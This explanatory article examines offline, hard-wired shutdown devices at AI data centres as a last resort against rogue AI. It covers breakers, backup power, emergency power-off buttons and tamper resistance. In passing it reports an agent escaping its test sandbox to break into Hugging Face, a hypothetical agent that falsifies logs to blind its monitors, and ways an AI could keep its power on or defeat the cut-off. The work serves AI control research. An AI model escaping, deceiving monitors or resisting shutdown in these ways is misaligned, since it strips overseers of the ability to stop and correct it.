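# Offline, hand-operated shutdown devices as a last resort against advanced AI

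## The proposal, its sources and what it must achieve

Offline, hand-operated shutdown devices are a proposed last resort against an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that has escaped human control. People would keep these devices around the world, beside the computers that run such systems. The devices would have no network connection and would work only when a person operated them by hand. If an AI system acted against its makers' intentions and every ordinary way of stopping it had failed, people at many sites would pull a handle to shut down the computers there.

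Offline, hand-operated shutdown devices are attractive partly because they have no data connection, wired or wireless, through which someone could attack them from a distance. An attacker would have to tamper with the device on the spot or influence the people around it. Another attraction is that a person decides whether to use the device. A shutdown system that takes orders over a network is itself worth attacking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions how to keep a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) from breaking into an "Off Switch" and shutting off other AI systems. A forged message cannot trigger a hand-operated device directly, although it may persuade a person to do so.

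People outside the field tend to come up with the idea of switching AI off by themselves. The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* describes a meeting where this was one of policymakers' key questions. Unplugging works on a small scale, but a worldwide shutdown is harder. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told USA Today in September 2026 that a kill switch for a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy": pull a plug, cut the power, block internet access.

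Erland Wittkotter, of the company ASI Safety Lab, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy make the fullest theoretical argument for simple devices in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021). They assume the worst adversary they can think of, a superintelligence able to rewrite any software it can reach. They suppose that its lasting advantage would be its ability to handle complex systems. Simple circuit-breakers that it could not access, directly or indirectly, would take away some of that advantage because they would leave it little complexity to exploit. They call this a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it.

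Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's argument needs more than an offline device. A device with no network connection can still contain a processor running software that someone corrupted in the factory or during a repair. They also worry about backdoors that an AI might leave in the design of a chip. The proposal is therefore strongest when the device is also hard-wired, meaning that it acts through a direct electrical or mechanical link, with no software between the handle and the effect. Here, "cut-off device" means any equipment that stops AI hardware by removing its power, its connections or its ability to work.

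### What an AI consists of, and what it means to lose control of one

An AI system is software, which needs physical hardware to store and run it. The core of a system such as a chatbot is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are kept in a file on a storage drive, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. To do so, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which combine them with numbers representing the user's text to compute an answer piece by piece. A large model needs many chips working together. Companies house these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with a large electricity supply, backup generators or batteries, cooling equipment and cables to the rest of the internet.

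Developers turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, by wrapping it in another program called a harness. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the model is like an actor and the harness is like the stage and the script. He said a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run on almost any computer on the internet. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another company's.

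The effect of a cut-off device depends on which part of the system it acts on. Cutting the power stops computation at once, but the weights stay on the drive and the system can start again when power returns. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy therefore treat memory, rather than power, as what people must finally clean or destroy. Cutting the network connection keeps the results inside the building while the chips go on computing. Destroying the chips stops them permanently, but a copy of the weights can still run on other chips. Copies matter even more because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

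The same white paper adopts RAND's definition of loss of control: "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The definition excludes misuse by a human operator and ordinary breakdowns, because in both cases the system has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers or users, whether or not it is conscious or hostile. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to complete its task.

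Colgan and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of when people would most want to cut the power. The hardware is in a known place, but the people who would normally stop the software cannot do so. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials, so no complete list of its access exists, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects nothing because the agent feeds it false logs, and the model's original developer has no control over the machines.

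That white paper sets out six measures in order of escalation. The first five are monitoring, withdrawing credentials and network access, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data centre's operator, and a forced disconnection from the internet. Cutting electricity from the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive measure. A hand-operated cut-off would also be a last resort, but it would be on site, and people could use it without waiting for the utility.

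### Four things that go by the name of kill switch

People use "kill switch" loosely. In May 2024 the press used the term for a pledge by AI companies, including Amazon, Google and Samsung, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The pledge had no legal force and did not define the thresholds (Fortune, 2024). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, starts from industrial safety, where refineries and chemical plants have long had systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. In AI, "kill switch" covers at least four separate things, and an argument for one often fails for another.

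Someone must operate an offline manual device on site, and it affects only one building or one cable. Nobody at headquarters can trigger it or call it off. Using many devices together requires coordinating the people who operate them.

A remote command travels over a network to software or a chip. It is fast and can be precise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Salesforce's commercial "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt a single request, a single agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that the agent needs. The article also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. All such commands pass through computers, and Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI agent might compromise the systems that would carry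 the shutdown order.

A dead man's switch stops the machines unless a person regularly prevents it, whereas a handle on the wall leaves them running until someone pulls it. The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* suggests a mechanical timer that controls an electric switch on the power line to a cluster of chips. If no human operator resets the timer, the switch cuts the power. This arrangement needs no network, so a dead man's switch can be as offline as the handle.

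Most politicians use "kill switch" to mean a legal power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. DW notes that this would involve technical steps by the company "rather than a physical switch". In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI uses the term similarly, for a set of procedures through which authorities could halt dangerous development. A legal power works only if someone receives the order, is willing to obey it and has a working means of doing so.

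Real arrangements mix these. OpenAI's new response procedure, as Axios reports it, is a remote command that works a little like a dead man's switch, because when monitoring raises an alarm, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company says it is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That is nearly the opposite of the offline proposal, in which a person makes the decision without software.

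### Where the idea comes from

The idea of cutting the power to thinking machines is about as old as the worry about them. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, suggested in a radio talk that people might keep such machines in a subservient position, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads this as a joke with a fair amount of common sense in it, while other readers see satire with a serious point. Turing mentioned the power cut only in passing, and added in the same sentence that humanity ought to feel greatly humbled even if it worked.

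Seventy years later Wittkotter and Yampolskiy produced the nearest thing to a worldwide design. They want every computing device on Earth to contain a component that, on receiving a signal, would lock out or erase any superintelligent software there. All countries would have to make the component compulsory in new devices, and in an emergency the law would allow devices without it to be destroyed. To answer the objection that an AI might kill or bribe the people in charge of the switch, they propose adding dead man's switches, which would fire if nobody were left or if anyone tampered with the mechanism. The scheme is far more ambitious than a handle in a data centre, but it works by remote command and so relies on signals and on encryption keys that the AI must never obtain.

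The physical, worldwide version of the proposal appears mostly in fragments. One sentence in a 2022 essay describes a hypothetical distributed network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters that would disable any infrastructure that seemed to be running rogue AI. Forum posts from 2025 and 2026 discuss related ideas, including timers, severed cables and destroyed data centres, but give little engineering detail. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes its mechanical timer in a few sentences and then declares technical considerations out of scope. LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much writing about AI risk, rejected some of these posts. The posts show that the idea circulates, but they are not authoritative sources.

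Researchers who write for governments give the physical cut-off a line or two. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists "last-resort shutdown measures" among its emergency tools and calls shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" so long as the AI systems are confined to data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more specific and describes unplugging a data centre from both its primary and its backup power supply, mostly in a diplomatic context. A country that has promised not to train a large model can show that its chips are idle by letting inspectors check from outside that they receive no electricity. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the "Off Switch" is closer to an institution than to a piece of equipment, and the agenda leaves open what a minimum version would look like, who should control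 it and when it should be used.

The Hugging Face break-in brought the subject into politics, and the House bill followed within days. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, and President Trump assured the public that "we'll have a little gear" to stop a misbehaving robot. The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment, saying the country cannot simply turn AI off. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at a data company, argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented two of the year's incidents. In one, models of the AI developer Anthropic reached live systems during tests. In the other, RubyGems, a public software registry, received more than 2,000 malicious packages, which researchers attributed to a swarm of OpenAI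 agents. The article blames both on failures of configuration, network monitoring and boundary-setting. This is a fair argument about prevention, but it is weaker against a device meant for use after prevention has failed.

Hardly any of the 2026 debate concerns physical shutdown devices operated by hand. Axios states that "there's no actual red button that can shut off AI". No text found so far works out a plan for a worldwide set of offline, hand-operated devices, including what they would look like, how many there should be, who would hold them and whose orders the holders would follow.

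### A test case

The idea is hard to assess without a definite version, because any objection to one version can be met with another. Suppose the world has 500 large AI data centres. Each has one offline, hard-wired cut-off device that disconnects both the grid and backup supplies, and five custodians who guard the device and operate it when needed. That makes 2,500 custodians in total.

These numbers are invented for the calculation and are neither counts of existing data centres nor figures anyone has proposed. The elements of the test case come from the literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes disconnecting both supplies, the purely mechanical link to the power line was suggested on a forum, and Wittkotter and Yampolskiy set out the principle of separation from anything the AI can touch. The test case covers only large data centres. Small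 server rooms, office machines and home computers have no device or custodian, which lowers the proposal's estimated cost but also its reach.

### Three conditions for a successful shutdown

For the 500 devices to serve their purpose, three conditions would have to hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how safeguards against AI might fail, identifies them as assumptions behind the claim that a computer can always be switched off: someone can recognise the danger in time, it can be traced to hardware within people's reach, and stopping it will not create a greater hazard. The study grants that all three can hold, especially where a system has clear boundaries and its operators have rehearsed the procedure, but it contains no data and no estimate of how often they would.

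The same study also writes the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

*C* = *f*(*L*, *O*, *A*, *I*, *D*, *B*)

*L* is the ability to locate the dangerous process, *O* is how far people can observe its behaviour, *A* is the availability of someone with effective authority to act, *I* is the ability to isolate or interrupt the parts involved, *D* is how much important services depend on the system, and *B* is the fallback capacity that would remain without it. The function has no specified form and the factors have no units, so it can't be used to calculate anything. It does show that a cut-off device makes a narrow contribution, because a better device raises only *I* unless the institution around it also improves the other five factors.

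The oldest objection concerns timing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, and later the writer Vernor Vinge, held that a machine would act so quickly that people would respond too late. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that this is true if the AI has access to weapons of mass destruction, but that otherwise people can limit in advance how much harm a fast attack could do. According to Axios, OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging, but it is a company's claim about an incident it already understands, and a system that falsifies its logs would give less warning. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and they observe that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands it. A hand-operated device cannot,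 because its custodians must first hear of the danger and be convinced of it. Whatever the AI has already set in motion elsewhere also continues after the power is off.

A local plug differs from a global one in that its custodian can stop only what runs in the building. If the rogue AI occupies several of the 500 data centres, someone has to know which; if it also runs outside them, no custodian can reach the part that does. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that finding many copies on consumer hardware, or on a botnet (a network of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge), could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Even inside a data centre, stopping one component need not stop the process it belongs to, as with Nguyen's example of a harness that changes models.

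Whether a shutdown meets the requirement to do no greater harm depends on what else the machines are doing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, gives driving as an example of a critical task that specialised systems must take over after a shutdown. A data centre may also run ordinary computing for banks, hospitals or shops, which a power cut would stop along with the AI. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against putting AI chips and other important computers in the same building. Sienicki and Sienicki note that where no substitute exists, an organisation can keep both the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but hardly be able to use them.

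Meeting either of the last two conditions makes the other harder to meet. If nobody can tell which data centres are running the rogue AI, the custodians could cut off all 500 without locating it among them, but they would also cut off every harmless service those sites support. If they wait until they know which ten to cut, they disrupt fewer services, but the AI can keep acting in the meantime.

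## How a hand-operated cut-off would work at a data centre

In the test case, each data centre has one device that disconnects both the grid and the backup supplies. A single switch could do this for a room of servers, but a very large site needs something more elaborate. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its capacity was about 946 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

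### From the grid to the chips

Electricity reaches a site of this size at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Transformers lower the voltage in stages. Switchgear between the stages consists of rows of cabinets whose circuit breakers can interrupt each line. Power distribution units then divide the supply among the racks, the frames that hold the servers. Power supplies in the racks convert it to low-voltage direct current for the chips.

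Two kinds of backup feed into this path. A standby generator burns fuel and needs some seconds to start. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) covers those seconds by switching almost instantly to energy stored in batteries, supercapacitors or flywheels, as Electrical Contractor's *UPS in Common Installations* explains. Some AI sites also generate their everyday electricity on the premises with gas turbines. A custodian who opened only the breaker at the grid connection would therefore cause an ordinary power cut, which the site is designed to handle. The batteries would take the load, the generators would start, and the AI could keep running for as long as the fuel lasted.

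Disabling a data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is not enough to cut power to its servers. A technical paper from TSEWG, an electrical engineering group of the US armed forces, describes the static bypass switch, which routes power around a UPS when one of its components fails. The bypass keeps servers running through a fault, and it could also keep them running through a badly planned shutdown. Some racks also have their own small batteries downstream of the building's last breaker, so opening the breakers would not disconnect them.

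A short calculation shows how much depends on where the device makes its cut. In a three-phase supply, the usual kind at large sites, the current *I* in each conductor follows from the power *P* and the voltage *V*, if the current and voltage rise and fall together:

*I* = *P* / (√3 × *V*)

At 230,000 volts, 946 MW requires about 2,400 amperes, which one large breaker can carry. At 415 volts, a common voltage inside data centres, it requires about 1.3 million amperes, or about 330 breakers if each carries 4,000 amperes. These voltages and ratings are typical values, not those of Colossus 2. Cutting power at the grid connection means opening very few breakers, but every battery and generator below that point stays connected. Cutting it just above the racks leaves only the racks' own batteries connected, but requires opening several hundred breakers.

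With that many breakers, reliability becomes a problem. If each one opens on command 999 times in 1,000 and failures are independent, the chance that all 330 open is 0.999³³⁰, or about 72%. One stuck breaker would leave almost 3 MW of equipment running, enough for several copies of a large model. Putting two breakers in series on every line, and having the device trip both, would reduce the chance that at least one line stays live to about 1 in 3,000. This benefit is lost if a single fault, such as a break in a shared control wire, can disable both breakers.

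The custodian only has to move a handle that releases a latch, and a compressed spring then forces the breaker's contacts apart. The spring is there because current tends to continue through the air as an arc when contacts separate, so the breaker must open very fast. The US National Electrical Code, the model wiring rules that local authorities adopt, similarly distinguishes the disconnecting means from the "remote disconnect control" that operates it, according to *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*, an article in EC&M, a magazine for electrical contractors. That control can be a button at the end of a wire, so it need not involve a network.

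Engineers can arrange that wire in two ways. In a shunt trip, operating the handle sends current to a coil, which releases the latch. If someone cuts the wire, the equipment keeps running, and people may not notice the fault until they need the device. In an undervoltage release, a steady current holds the latch and operating the handle interrupts it, so a cut wire shuts the equipment down at once. An owner who mainly fears accidental outages has reason to prefer the shunt trip. The undervoltage release is safer against an adversary who might sabotage the wire, although any loose connection could then stop part of the site. Dead man's timers also shut equipment down when an expected signal stops.

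### The buttons that data centres already have

Many data centres already contain a hand-operated cut-off, the emergency power-off (EPO) button. It usually sits beside the exit of a computer room and trips the breakers that supply the room. TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button* traces it to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon that caused more than $6 million in damage. According to IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), a talk for engineers, the fire began when someone stored magnetic tape too close to a lamp. Three years after the fire, the US National Fire Protection Association published its first standard for protecting computer rooms, now known as NFPA 75.

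The button exists for firefighters, who need to be sure that equipment has no power before they spray water on it. A battery that still feeds the room is a problem for them, as it would be for a custodian trying to stop AI. EC&M's *Understanding Requirements for IT Equipment* (2018) explains that the disconnect must therefore isolate the UPS, its supply and output circuits, and the battery from the load. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* adds that it must cut power to the room's dedicated cooling and close the fire and smoke dampers. The code already describes most of what the test case requires of a device, at the scale of a room or a zone within one.

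One server room at the University of California, San Diego has a covered button at each exit door, and pressing any of them cuts all the power in the room. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* tells people who see a danger to look for staff first and press the button themselves only if they find nobody.

US rules do not require every data centre to have such a button. The relevant part of the electrical code, Article 645, is optional, and an owner who adopts it can follow looser wiring rules but must install the button. Even then, a "critical operations data system", one that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity, can do without the button if it has an approved shutdown procedure, qualified staff on hand at all hours, smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable cables. Almost any commercial data centre could qualify on grounds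 of business continuity, and EC&M concedes that the definition is open to broad interpretation.

The exemption dates from a 2011 revision and was meant to reduce accidental or malicious interruptions, according to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010). The revision also let owners negotiate a different place for the button with local inspectors, instead of putting one at every main exit. The industry has thus spent years making hand-operated shutdown harder, for good commercial reasons, and a rule requiring cut-off devices at the largest AI sites would reverse that.

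Accidental presses of the emergency power-off button have been a major cause of data centre outages, usually because someone mistook it for a door release, according to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*. The best-documented recent case occurred at the control centre of the New York subway on 29 August 2021. The grid voltage dipped at 8:25 pm and some mechanical equipment stopped. At 9:06 everything connected to one power distribution unit lost power because someone had pressed an emergency button that lacked its protective cover. Staff reset the breakers at 10:30 and had all systems working again at 11:15, according to Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*.

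Newsday reports that the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains, about half of those running. Many riders walked out along the tracks, so emergency crews had to search the tunnels, which prolonged the interruption. NBC New York reports that someone "apparently" pressed the switch. One press took effect immediately, but resetting the breakers took 84 minutes. The engineering firm HDR attributed the delay to poorly organised maintenance and the lack of a proper system for monitoring the power distribution.

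*Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) describes how, on 15 April 2007, a disgruntled technician deliberately pressed the emergency power-off button at the data centre that controls California's electrical grid. The FBI called it sabotage, and officials said it could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday. A hand-operated cut-off could be misused in the same way if any one authorised person could operate it alone.

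These incidents are good evidence that one person with ordinary equipment can cut the power to an important installation in a moment. They are poor evidence of how often such devices fail, because a button that did nothing during a drill would not make the news. None involved a site of hundreds of megawatts or an opponent trying to keep the power on. The usual remedies for accidental shutdowns are modest. EC&M, for example, suggests a breakaway lock, which a person can break in an emergency but not by leaning on it.

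### Why the handle should bypass software

Much of *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, carries over to data centres. The standard requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override whatever else the machine is doing. The machine must then stay stopped until a person resets the device, and the reset must not itself restart the machine.

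Many large breakers have a motor that recharges the spring and a coil that closes the contacts on a remote command. After a shutdown, a rogue AI with access to the building's control system might use these to close the breakers again. Engineers can prevent this with a lockout relay, which trips a group of breakers and blocks them from closing until somebody resets it by hand. Similarly, the US electrical code requires that people be able to lock a large battery system's disconnect in the open position if its controls are out of sight of the batteries, according to EC&M's *The NEC and Storage Batteries*.

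The standard also requires designers to ensure that nobody has to weigh the effects before activating the stop. This makes sense for a lathe, where a needless stop wastes a few minutes, but is much harder to achieve for a data centre on which hospitals or banks may depend. ISO permits a stop to cover only some of the linked machinery where stopping all of it would create further hazards, so a site could have a separate handle for each hall. Custodians could then do less damage by mistake, but they would need to know which halls the AI was using.

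A related standard, IEC 60204-1, defines how abruptly a machine should stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power, as Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains. Control Design gives the example of an unstable load that could fall over if the machine holding it stopped too sharply. Similarly, servers that lose power without shutting down properly lose unsaved work and may come back with damaged files.

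Category 0 is the better choice against a rogue AI because it doesn't depend on the servers' cooperation. A Category 1 stop relies on software to save its work and close down, and the AI may control that software. It could ignore the shutdown command or use the extra minute to copy itself elsewhere. A mechanical timer could open the breakers after a fixed delay whatever the servers had done, but the AI would still have been warned. A Category 0 stop does lose work that a Category 1 stop would save, and it jolts the grid when 946 MW of demand disappears at once.

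Nuclear regulators reached a similar design for a different reason. As power plants replaced older instruments with computers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became concerned about common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. For example, four computers running the same program give little protection against an error in that program. Draft NRC guidance (2015) warns that software errors could defeat hardware redundancy, and the NRC was still revising its advice in *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024).

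Nuclear plants have safety controls that operators can work by hand. The Atomic Energy Commission had a guide on them in 1973, before digital systems were common. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends connecting the manual controls to the safety equipment downstream of the digital system's outputs, so that a computer fault cannot block them. The manual and automatic routes should share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the devices that carry out the action. No single failure should prevent the action by either route, and the action should run to completion once an operator starts it. The commission announced the final revision in the Federal Register (2010).

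At a data centre, the cut-off would act downstream of the building management system, the programmable controllers and the digital relays that protect the switchgear. The wire from the handle should end at the coil that releases the breaker's latch. A red button that only sends a signal to the building management software is not hard-wired, even if that software has no internet connection.

The nuclear precedent has limits. The draft guide does not require hard-wiring, since it also allows manual controls that work through simple, dedicated digital equipment, provided it differs from the main system. The manual controls also mostly serve as backups to automatic ones. If a protective action depends on people alone, designers must consider how long an operator will have to analyse the problem and respond, normally 30 minutes. A worldwide set of handles has no automatic layer of its own, so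 under the nuclear approach it would suit an emergency that develops over half an hour or more, and would need special justification for a faster one.

ISO says that a machine's emergency stop complements other safeguards and must not replace them. At an AI data centre, those safeguards would include restrictions on what the system can access and monitoring of what it does. Installing a hand-operated cut-off would not justify relaxing them.

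### Cutting the power, the network or the chips

Power is only one of the things a custodian could cut. The alternatives differ most in what they leave behind.

| Cut-off | When the AI at the site stops | What survives | How people reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting all power, including backups | Within about a second, or minutes if racks have their own batteries | Chips, and weights on storage drives | Reset the breakers and restart the servers, in hours or longer |
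| Disconnecting the network | It does not stop, but loses contact with the outside | Everything on the site, including the running AI | Reconnect or repair the cables |
| Destroying the chips | At once, on every chip that the device reaches | Weights on storage drives | Buy and install new chips, probably over months |

None of the three affects copies of the weights held elsewhere. A power cut does erase the chips' working memory, including any work an agent had not saved. Because the weights survive on the drives, the cut-off only gives people time to remove or erase them before anyone restores power. They may prefer to keep one copy under guard so that investigators can study what went wrong.

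Disconnecting the network is less disruptive than cutting the power because it preserves the evidence and any work that needs no outside connection. But it leaves the AI running in a building where it may be able to influence equipment such as the cooling, the door locks and the UPS controls. A large site normally has several fibre routes, and one forgotten cable or wireless link would leave the AI connected to the outside. People could disconnect the network first to limit the spread and then cut the power, if they were confident that the AI could not take advantage of the delay.

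As an option between these two, people could disconnect the high-speed cables between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a version of this for treaties, in which groups of, say, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but have outside links too slow for a large training run. The design is meant to leave enough capacity for a finished model to answer text requests. It is therefore much less useful for stopping a dangerous AI that already exists than for preventing the creation of one, since a copy might fit inside a single group.

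The same report describes hardware that can destroy chips, meant to stop their owners from evading an agreement. A secure processor beside each AI chip would enforce the agreed rules, and an enclosure around it could ruin the chip if it detected tampering. A last-resort device that used this hardware would again depend on a processor, and so on software, to carry out the shutdown after someone pulled the handle. It would also make mistakes permanent. If the button in New York had destroyed equipment instead of disconnecting it, a missing plastic cover could have left the subway without part of its control centre for months.

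Disconnecting all power is a better first response than cutting the network or destroying the chips. It stops the computation, which a network cut does not, and people can undo it if they were wrong. Destroying chips makes sense only when people expect someone to restore the power against their wishes.

### Whether an offline device can be hacked

In September 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, warned an industry conference in California that most current safety work is in software and assumes that people can shut off the hardware underneath. "I am not saying that we can't pull the plug on that hardware," he said, as quoted in TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, but he called the models devious and wanted to be sure. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*, reports that OpenAI proposed kill switches built into AI hardware,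 sensors that report abnormal behaviour, and protected areas within chips.

The reports of the speech do not describe how a model could keep its power on, so the speech is a warning about an untested assumption rather than evidence that the assumption is false. Ho's remedy is also different from a hand-operated device, because it puts the safeguards in the chips. These could act faster and more selectively than a person at a breaker, but they add circuits and code that someone has to trust.

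In a 2022 forum exchange, participants discussed the suggestion, mentioned earlier, of a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would disable any infrastructure running a rogue AI. One participant suspected that such a system would have to be complex, because recognising a rogue AI is difficult, and that anything so complex could be hacked. A commenter replied that a system's vulnerability depends on how people build and connect it, and above all on what an attacker can control, rather than on its complexity. A remote attacker can do very little with a computer that runs a fixed program from read-only memory and accepts only a few strictly defined messages, but may be able to do a great deal with an ordinary computer on an open network, even if its task is trivial.

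The commenter then saw that a system looking for a rogue AI in network traffic has to read traffic the AI may have written, so the attacker controls some of its input. The commenter's design therefore separated the machines that read the traffic from a central supervisor. These machines could send the supervisor only short alerts in a fixed format and a regular signal that they were still working. A person would review each alert before anything happened. Even so, an attacker who took over a reading machine might send a false alert or suppress a true one.

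The first participant accepted that a really simple system gives an attacker nothing to hack, but argued that an imprecise detector would either shut down harmless computers or let a rogue AI pass. The participant added that a precise detector could not plausibly stay precise without updates while AI keeps changing, and that an attacker could target the people and machines that supply those updates. The commenter had already observed that a detector with a high error rate may not be worth building, even if nobody hacks it.

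A handle on a wall avoids most of this because it does not detect anything. It receives no traffic or updates, and a wire to a trip coil has no program to corrupt. By the commenter's test, a remote attacker controls nothing in the device. This supports Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's preference for simple circuit-breakers, though for a slightly different reason than theirs. A simple device helps mainly because it has so few inputs. But whoever tells the custodians to use the handle must still detect that a shutdown is needed.

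That person will probably rely on software. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

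Indicators beside the handle can mislead people too. After a custodian operates the device, a screen might show that the hall has no power while one section is still running on batteries. If the screen gets its data from the building management system, whoever controls that system also controls what the screen shows. Under the NRC's draft guide, displays should be unambiguous and close to the manual controls, and they count as part of the safety system where an action has no automatic alternative. A data centre could follow this with lamps or voltmeters wired directly to the supply that feeds the racks. A custodian could also check by walking into the hall and listening for the fans.

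False readings can cause shutdowns as well as prevent them. NFPA 75 calls for cutting power to electronic equipment when a gas fire-suppression system discharges, unless a risk assessment justifies keeping it on. An attacker who could trigger the fire system might therefore shut down a site without touching its cut-off device. Repeated false alarms would also give the owner a reason to disable the connection between the fire system and the power supply.

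The forum commenter assumed that an attacker with physical access to a machine can compromise it, and this applies to a handle too. Someone could disconnect its wire, jam a breaker or install a defective relay at the factory. An AI would need a robot or a human accomplice to do these things, so the design still includes guards and locked doors, although someone could deceive or bribe the guards.

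*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often replace technical safeguards that nobody has perfected yet. A hard-wired cut-off suits this approach unusually well because a technician can trace the wire from the handle to a coil and measure whether current flows, whereas nobody can tell what a processor will do by looking at it. But some breakers contain electronic trip units with their own software, so the technician must also check that the coil releases the latch without them.

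Maintenance may be the greater weakness, because it can leave gaps in the cut-off without any attacker. Electricians might disconnect a control circuit to work on it safely and forget to reconnect it, or a site might add a hall with new generators without extending the cut-off to cover them. The sure way to find such gaps is to operate the device and see whether anything keeps running, but few owners will agree to shut down a 946 MW site for a test. They could test one hall at a time during planned maintenance. Many large breakers also slide partly out of their cabinets into a test position, where staff can trip them without interrupting the supply. That would show whether the handle releases every latch connected to it, but it would not reveal a generator that nobody had connected to the cut-off.

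## Electromagnetic pulses and cutting the internet by hand

The cut-off devices in the test case would not reach a rogue AI running on machines in server rooms, offices or homes, and people might not know where all those machines are. Two proposals don't require people to get to each machine. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy, could damage electronics over a wide area by inducing high voltages in them. Shutting down the internet would leave the machines running but make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together.

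### A network of pulse emitters

The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested a distributed network of non-nuclear pulse emitters in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He combined it with a much more secure internet and called the result an "AI immune system". Some people who worry about AI hope that a single institution will carry out a "pivotal act", one large intervention that puts humanity on a safer path. Critch argued that a laboratory with such a plan would frighten its rivals into trying to act first. He thought it safer for several states and companies to do parts of the work separately, such as designing the emitters and installing them in various countries. He offered the emitters as a simplified example and admitted that they needed many more details and improvements.

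Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that the plan sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Dividing the work among several countries does not resolve these problems, because any country that stays out leaves a gap in the network and those that join have to trust whoever decides when to fire the emitters.

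Critch's version is not purely manual, because the network would also have to detect the rogue AI. A custodian could instead fire each emitter by hand. The emitter would then be like the handle in a data centre, except that it could work through a wall and might ruin the equipment permanently.

A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems doubted that anyone could build such an emitter. As far as the commenter knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosive warheads, so the network would amount to missiles aimed at suspected computers. If the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia, the network's owners would have to fire into another country.

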